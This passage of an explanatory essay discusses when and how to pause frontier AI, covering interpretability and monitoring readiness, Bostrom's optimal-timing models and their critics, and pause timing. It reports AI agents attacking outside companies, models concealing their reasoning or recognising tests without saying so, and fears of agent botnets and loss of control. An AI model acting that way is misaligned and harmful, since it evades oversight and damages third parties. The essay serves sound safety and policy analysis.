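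The legal response will take longer. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, but it does not plan to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation until 2027, more than six months after the breach.

This was a fairly mild incident. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Australia had also never dealt with anything like it, and a government would probably react faster to an attack that shut down hospitals. But it could only react once it knew about the attack, and in this case a company took almost three months to tell the government.

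### How ready safety research is

Catching an agent in the act requires a way to tell what it is doing and why. One common method is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Another is interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand those calculations completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety method that works today could therefore become less useful before researchers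 have anything to replace it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific problems. Researchers can evidently change direction quickly when they think time is short. But two leading teams have also stopped making a full understanding of models their main goal, though it might have provided much stronger evidence that a model is safe. Even an 18-month project may take too long. One that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

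*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more promising new tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains one copy of the model to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

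Such information is valuable because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could sound plausible and still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

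The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious. It notes that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't understand their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Other safety work has gone faster than planned. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, a system that could find jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. It focused on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it finished on 6 October, 87 days early, with an automated system.

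This task suited automation because a computer can make huge numbers of attempts and people can compare the results with those of human testers. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model has hidden goals. In a short window, researchers may therefore make a lot of progress on safeguards against misuse but much less on misalignment, where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### Whether a crisis would speed things up

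Governments can act quickly after a scare. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. They signed one in August 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the final round of talks took less than two weeks. But they reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them. An emergency agreement on AI might leave out inspection for the same reason.

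Amodei believes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, made the risks of AI undeniable in 2026, and he reports that policymakers have become more willing to act. He argues that detailed laws in earlier years might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main risks, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He now wants compulsory testing, with a government power to block unsafe models, but worries that the first official steps are at least a year behind the technology.

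Some lawmakers doubt that legislation can keep up with AI. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call recent incidents with AI agents a "warning shot". The five state legislators, who led the way on AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, still want governments to act. But they expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently move, so they ask the companies to agree on a pace immediately. In the same month, Leicht judged that Congress was unlikely to act in time and noted that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing.

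A warning also has to come early enough for a government to act on it. Suppose the window lasts 36 months, a serious incident is equally likely in any of them, and a government needs three months to hear about it and nine to respond. The incident would have to happen in the first 24 months, so the government has a two-in-three chance of acting in time. If the response took as long as the EU AI Act did, even an incident on the first day would come too late.

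People may also disagree about whether a warning is serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that if each advance is modest, people may never all agree that something extraordinary is happening. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. This would prevent arguments about what counts as a warning, but only if outsiders could measure AI's share of the work. As METR found at Anthropic, much of the best evidence about automation is inside the companies.

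AI might help settle such arguments. In one experiment described by MacAskill and Moorhouse, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. AI could also check lobbyists' claims, forecast the effects of a law or find a compromise that negotiators had missed. But people who know how persuasive AI can be might stop listening to it, even when it is right.

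AI could shorten some official procedures too. Amodei expects AI-designed drugs to have larger effects, which would allow smaller trials. In a typical trial, doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He also wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

How much time AI saves depends on which step it speeds up. In the inspection example, parliament spent 18 months on the law. If drafting took 3 of those months and the other 15 went to debates, hearings and votes, an AI system that drafted the law in an afternoon would shorten the 30-month plan to about 27 months.

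## Calculating how long a delay is worth its cost

People go on dying while safety research is under way, and a war or a pandemic could strike before it is finished. A short formula gives the point at which one more year of research no longer makes up for one more year of exposure to these other dangers. That point depends heavily on whether the aim is to help people alive today or to keep humanity going.

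### The basic formula

Suppose a launch of superintelligence today would go fatally wrong with probability p₀, and safety research reduces that risk at a steady rate r. After t years, the launch risk is p₀e^(−rt). The rate r is one measure of *safety productivity*, or how much a month of safety research reduces the risk from later models. If p₀ is 50% and r is 0.2 a year, the risk falls by about 18% each year, to 41% after one year and 18% after five.

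Meanwhile, there is a background hazard of m a year that something else ends the wait. The chance of getting through t years is e^(−mt), so the chance that everything goes well is

W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

To find the best delay, compare what a little more waiting gains with what it loses. Let p be the launch risk at that moment. Research lowers it by rp a year, which is the gain. The loss is m(1 − p) a year, because dying during the wait costs nothing extra in the cases where the launch would have killed everyone anyway. Waiting is worthwhile while rp is greater than m(1 − p). The two are equal when

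p = m/(m + r).

The rule is therefore to wait until the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + r), then launch. Setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to that value gives the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m].

If today's risk is already below m/(m + r), the best delay is zero.

For someone alive today, m is mainly the chance of dying of ordinary causes. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a hazard of 1/40, or 0.025 a year. With p₀ at 50% and r at 0.2, this person should wait until the launch risk falls to 11%, which takes about 7.5 years. In the first year, research lowers the launch risk by 9 percentage points, while the expected loss from waiting is a little over 1 point. In the ninth year, research would lower the risk by less than 2 points, and the expected loss from waiting would be more than 2.

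For humanity as a whole, m covers only disasters that would end it or permanently ruin its future. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, launch should wait until its risk falls to 0.5%, which takes about 23 years. Faster research shortens both delays. If r is 2, the risk falls by 86% a year, and the best delays are about 1.9 years for the person and 3.5 for humanity.

The next table shows the chance of a good outcome for several delays, with r back at 0.2.

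| Delay in years | Chance that a person alive today benefits | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 77% |
| 7.5 | 74% | 88% |
| 15 | 67% | 96% |
| 23 | 56% | 97% |
| 50 | 29% | 95% |

The two aims conflict less than the gap between 7.5 and 23 years suggests. If the delay is extended from 7.5 years to 15, the person loses 7 points and humanity gains 8. If it is extended from 15 to 23, the person loses another 11 points and humanity gains only 1, so someone who cared about both would have little reason to go that far.

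The rule matches a model that Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder weighs the state risk of waiting against the step risk of launching. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, m. The chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, grows by a fraction rp/(1 − p) each year. Setting this equal to m gives p = m/(m + r) again.

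Binder also noticed that a government or company has a higher m than humanity does, because it can be destroyed in a disaster that humanity survives. With r at 0.2, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would be willing to launch once the risk fell to 4.8%, almost ten times humanity's threshold of 0.5%. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 6% to 4% could then do harm, because the government would launch immediately when humanity would be better off if it waited many more years.

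### What happens if the inputs are wrong

Nobody has measured p₀ or r for superintelligence, so the exact number of years means little. But launching too early can be a worse mistake than waiting for research that fails. Suppose a planner who cares about people alive today expects r to be 0.2 and waits 7.5 years, but the research achieves nothing. The chance of a good outcome falls from 50% to 41%, a loss of 9 points. If the planner launches immediately and the research would have worked, the chance is 50% instead of 74%, a loss of 24 points. In this example, waiting is better if the research has more than about a 27% chance of working.

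Research may also never be able to push the launch risk below 5%. In that case, the best delay for humanity hardly changes, at about 23 years, but the chance of a good outcome drops from 97% to 92%. A planner who followed the original rule and waited for the risk to fall to 0.5% would never launch.

The formula also assumes that somebody can hold back every launch for the whole delay. How long a delay could last in practice is a separate question, and a serious one if the delay is 23 years.

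### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's paper takes the *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Most earlier work on the timing of superintelligence, including Bostrom's own, took the *impersonal view*, which also counts people who may come to exist.

Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that critics often invoke. The patient might die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk of death on any given day is small, but it adds up, and the patient will probably be dead within months. There can still be a case for waiting despite that risk, because a better surgeon may become available later.

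The comparison fits because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence might develop treatments that restore old people to full health. In reply to the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

The simplest version of the argument offers two options, launching immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to about 0.07%, the present level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If the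 launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. This holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure holds only if a successful launch immediately gives everyone on Earth the new treatments. If only a tenth of people got them and the rest gained nothing, remaining life expectancy after a success would average 176 years and the limit would be 77%.

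A go/no-go choice also leaves out the option of launching later, once the risk is lower. Bostrom's next model therefore looks for the best delay. It works like the basic formula but adds up years of life, so the years before the launch count for something and people can still die after it. The best delay becomes

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly hazard before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the hazard after it (1/1,400). In the example with p₀ at 50% and r at 0.2, this adds about two months to the 7.5 years.

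The table gives Bostrom's results. Each column is a level of risk for a launch today, and each row is the percentage by which research cuts the remaining risk each year.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
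| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects an error in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which prints 14.3. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion found the error by recalculating the table, and the formula also gives 31.4.

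An early launch is best if safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research hardly reduces the risk, people die of other causes during the wait and the launch becomes almost no safer. If research reduces the risk very quickly, most of the reduction comes within a year or two. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a rate between these extremes. With a 50% risk today and a background hazard of 0.025, the basic formula gives no delay if r, the rate at which research reduces the risk, is below 0.025. The best delay then rises to a maximum of 9.3 years when r is about 0.08, and falls at higher rates. Pessimism about safety research can therefore be a reason to launch sooner. Many pessimists would find this hard to accept, but they can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting some part of the model, such as its restriction to people alive today.

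### How many people die during a delay

The model treats death as equally likely in every year, so it overstates the harm of short delays. A constant hazard of 0.025 means that 17% of the people now alive would die within 7.5 years. But 62 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.8%, so the real share would be nearer 6%. The average person has about 40 years left, and most of their risk of dying comes towards the end of that time.

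With m at 0.8% and the other numbers unchanged, the basic formula gives a best delay of about 13 years instead of 7.5. The true figure would be a little lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The correction doesn't affect Bostrom's general argument, but it adds years to the delay the argument supports.

Better medicine would also lengthen the best delay. Bostrom supposes that people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with a lower risk of death over that time than they would face in 10 years at present rates. In the basic formula, cutting m from 0.025 to 0.0025 raises the best delay from 7.5 years to 18.5.

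One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models the effect of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. The criticism is fair, since the paper is about the best time to launch, and that could move by a decade. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But longevity research has been slow so far, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

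A delay could also become more dangerous. AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start a major war, which would raise m. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above it. In every row, research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

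| Assumption | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

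*Discounting* means caring less about a benefit the further away it is. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33. A successful launch then makes the future less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the go/no-go limit falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting weakens the case for an immediate launch more than any other change. With a 50% risk and research that cuts it by only 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

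A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If that life is twice as good, the go/no-go limit rises to 72% even with discounting. But even if it were a thousand times better, an immediate launch would not always be best. The years before the launch would then hardly count, so people would mainly want the best chance of reaching the years after it, and waiting for safer AI can still improve that chance.

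Discounting then has the opposite effect. A 3% discount rate works like an extra 3% yearly chance of dying, because both make later benefits worth less. In the basic formula, m rises from 0.025 to 0.055, and the best delay with a 50% risk and r at 0.2 falls from 7.5 years to 4.2. Discounting therefore favors a longer delay for someone who expects a life like today's but slightly longer, and a shorter one for someone who expects paradise.

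Few people would bet their life on a coin toss for a chance to double the years they have left. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before, using a typical figure from studies of how people value their health. This makes the delays slightly longer. With a 50% risk today and a 10% yearly cut, the cautious planner waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. Someone who finds that absurd may be more cautious than people in these studies typically are, or may care about something the model leaves out.

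### Whose deaths count most

No single delay is best for everyone alive. In the basic formula, with p₀ at 50% and r at 0.2, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying would want to wait 2 years, and someone with a 0.5% chance would want to wait 15. A person who will probably die within months would want to launch immediately. People whose lives are miserable would also accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

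Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would shorten the best delay, since these groups gain most from getting AI sooner. Bostrom finds that the younger populations of poor countries don't cancel this effect, because people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

The best delay would be much longer if a life can be full, in the sense that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection, and a reckless launch could deprive them of years that the old have already had. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. Even under present conditions, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged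 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which counts against the view.

Many old people would also accept a longer delay for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so these preferences might roughly cancel out. That may be right for relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't account for grandchildren who haven't been born.

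### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about delay in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which focuses mainly on the impersonal view. The paper starts with an apparent argument for haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

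But the stars will last for billions of years, so even these losses are a tiny share of the total. If people could use the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of what was possible, while extinction would lose all of it. So cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10 million years.

That figure shows how little is lost by delay on this view, not how long a pause should be. In the basic formula, losing a billionth of the future each year adds only 0.000000001 to m. If that were the only loss, and research kept cutting the risk at an r of 0.2, the best delay would be about 92 years, by which time the launch risk would be about one in 200 million. Adding a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year shortens the best delay to 23 years. So even someone who cares about the far future above everything else has reason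 to launch eventually, almost entirely because of the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime.

The 2003 paper also concluded that the person-affecting view gives much more weight to speed, because people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out that side of the argument in detail.

Most people probably hold a mix of these two views. A LessWrong commenter calculated how long a delay could be if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk today and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive today is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. With this change, the delay was at least 4 years in every case in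 Bostrom's table.

This result may be especially useful because it shows how fragile the case for the shortest delays is. The life expectancy curve is fairly flat near its peak, so accepting a slightly lower life expectancy allows a much longer delay. But the extra time improves safety only if research reduces the risk; otherwise, the lost life expectancy brings no benefit.

### Objections and replies

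The paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argues that the paper's restriction to people alive today works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and, when challenged, answer that it only follows from one moral view. Häggström also fears that politicians and AI executives will take the results literally.

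Bostrom writes that the analysis alone implies no particular policy, partly because nobody controls the date of a launch and a badly run pause could backfire. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each carry some weight, and he thinks they are worth studying one at a time. But the paper sometimes omits the qualification that its claims depend on the person-affecting view. Its conclusion, for example, calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence. Häggström's complaint about the presentation is therefore partly justified, though it doesn't affect the calculations.

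Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a deeper criticism on LessWrong, which is that the model counts how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. People may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He thinks AI could help them understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

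That reply concedes a lot, because if people alive today want humanity to survive them, even a person-affecting view should count its survival among their interests. Another commenter pressed this point, saying that politicians would think it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

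The evidence on what people want is mixed. One defender of the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But someone can hold that opinion and still refuse to accept a 20% chance of dying in exchange for a long life. Häggström expects most people would reject such an offer outright.

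Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom holds that an analysis of the risks can inform a decision whoever makes it. That is true, but it leaves the comparison with surgery incomplete, because the right to refuse is a large part of what makes dangerous operations acceptable.

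Bostrom writes in a footnote that the chance of disaster could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A LessWrong commenter objected that the go/no-go model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from letting technology advance. The objection still identifies a loss that averages hide, because everyone dying together is worse than the sum of the separate deaths.

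In the models, a failed launch is also no worse than death. One commenter thought it more likely that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, perhaps for ever. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as the successful one is good, a launch would be worth (1 − 2x) × 1,400 years, and the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Leaving out permanent tyranny is a serious gap, because it is one of the reasons to worry about lock-in.

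A rule based on the interests of the living would not postpone the launch for ever, because the launch risk falls during the wait. If the best delay is three years today, it will be two years a year from now, provided that m and r stay the same. This answers one commenter's objection that there will always be living people with 40 years left, for whom waiting would also be best under the model. Bostrom does see a related danger. The people in charge may never be very old or very sick, so each new group of leaders could prefer to wait a little longer.

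### Weighing extinction against prosperity

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simple version of his model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones acknowledges that he made up the risk figures.

How long society should run the AI depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer. Society should run the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that is a ratio of 10.

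If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the ratio rises very slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on. A small change in the yearly risk, which nobody knows, can therefore reduce the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

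Economists often assume that extra wealth loses its value faster than this. With one standard setting, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so society runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. Under this assumption, even infinite wealth would justify only a modest risk, because it can improve anyone's life by only a limited amount.

Longer lives are the exception. If AI also cures diseases, it saves lives as well as endangering them, and Jones finds that large risks can then become acceptable. Bostrom's high limits depend on the same assumption. If superintelligence made people very rich but didn't lengthen their lives, most of his case for speed would disappear.

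Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* has no option to wait for better safety research. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include one. The original code settled on answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. After a correction in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was worthwhile in some of the cases.

People may disagree about the right delay because they have different attitudes to risk. Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble, because extra income would do more for them. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, he notes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, they would choose to launch earlier than most of the people whose lives were at stake would, even if everyone agreed on p₀, r and m.

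## Choosing when to pause and in what form

A government that can pause AI development for a year has to decide when to do it. It could pause now, before models become more capable, or wait until just before the most dangerous systems go into use. Safety researchers get more time to prepare for every later model if the pause comes early, but a late pause lets them study the dangerous system itself.

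### What a pause removes and what it leaves

A pause removes step risk while it lasts, because nobody moves to a more capable model. But state risk continues, because companies keep running the models they already have.

Suppose running today's best model carries a 0.5% chance of disaster each month, and each upgrade carries a one-off chance of 4%. A company planning three upgrades next year would face a risk of about 11.5% from them. A one-year pause would postpone that risk, but running the present model during the pause would still carry a risk of about 6%. If the company then made the same three upgrades and they were no safer, the pause would have increased the total risk. Researchers would have to cut the risk of each upgrade to about 2% to keep the total risk from rising.

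The best time to pause depends on how dangerous it is to keep running the current model and how much researchers can learn from it about later models.

### The case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the time before AGI is released into the years until it exists and any pause after that. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will work on AGI. Once it exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects safety progress to then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, close to its pre-AGI rate for several years, and very slow after that.

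Suppose a launch would carry a 40% risk when the system first exists. Three months of work halve that to 20%, another year halves it to 10%, and after that research cuts the risk by only a tenth each year. For people alive today, with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from other causes, the best pause lasts 15 months. Waiting another year would lower the launch risk by 1 percentage point, but they would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. If researchers had spent the same 15 months on weaker systems, cutting the risk by a tenth a year, they would have lowered it only from 40% to 35%.

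Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the cases he models, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, reaching AGI sooner is better, because the period of fast safety progress then begins while more people are still alive. In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best plan launches it after 1.3 years. Bostrom assumes this fast progress and gives reasons to expect it, but nobody can measure it before AGI exists.

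Bostrom also thinks that people will have more control over a late pause. The date of AGI depends on technical difficulty and fierce competition, whereas a few company leaders or officials might be able to hold back a finished system. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause again, if they decide the first pause was pointless.

The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research and government. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the point when AI fully automates coding. In August 2026, its members' median forecasts for that point fell between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, but all of them want a moderate trial now.

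Governments have good reasons not to leave the whole pause until later. A government that plans to act at a milestone may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. An early trial pause would also give inspectors practice and set a precedent. These reasons hold even if an early slowdown produces little useful safety research.

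### What Amodei's two essays commit to

Amodei's position falls between an immediate stop and a pause just before launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

Two developments convinced Amodei that pacing had become necessary. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In July, OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

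The September essay commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The rest of the plan requires AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

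In the second essay, from 30 November, Amodei goes further and proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the pacing element would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

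Anthropic has also acted without waiting for the law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, or longer if safety work falls behind. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training.

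The law would lengthen this last wait to perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. But even that would add much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

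Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation. If six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a loss of control, waiting 14 days each time gains 84 days. This estimate is more generous than Gould and Bostock's, but Häggström still finds the delay hopelessly inadequate. He wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects an unconditional stop but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

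Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The company's commitments are real and require some sacrifice, but they amount to weeks of delay. Most of the extra time Amodei wants would have to come from laws that Congress hasn't passed.

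### The case for pausing early

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, gives the most detailed argument for an early pause. Gan models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The AI company in the model uses half its computing power for capability research, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and its own AI models increasingly speed up the research.

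Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly hazards. A 75% chance of disaster corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−1.386), or 0.25. In the model, a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

At the start of takeoff, all 1.386 still lies ahead. The value of pausing for a month is the rate of learning times the hazard ahead, minus the hazard of running the present model in the meantime:

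0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117.

A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to about 72%, and a 12-month pause lowers it to 40%. Each additional month lowers it slightly less than the month before, because earlier research has already removed some of the hazard.

A one-month pause helps less the later it starts, because there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce and the model that the company keeps running is more dangerous. From month 15.9 onwards, pausing for a month adds risk. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. By the end, running the newest model without further upgrades carries a hazard of 0.6 a month, which would mean a 45% chance of disaster over a month in which researchers learned nothing.

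The value of a pause also depends on how the company uses its computing power during it. If the company moves the capability researchers' share to safety, a month at the start saves 0.255 instead of 0.117, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives everything to customers, pausing remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

These figures come from judgement rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% risk, the reduced risk of 40% and the 18-month takeoff only as examples. Gan then assumed that a one-year pause at the start would produce the drop from 75% to 40%, and chose the productivity of safety research to match. The 0.117 therefore mostly reflects a guess about what a year would achieve, and isn't independent evidence that the pause would work.

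Other forecasters see much less danger. Gan cites one group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. Lower estimates make every month of pause worth less, though they don't by themselves change which month is best.

### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

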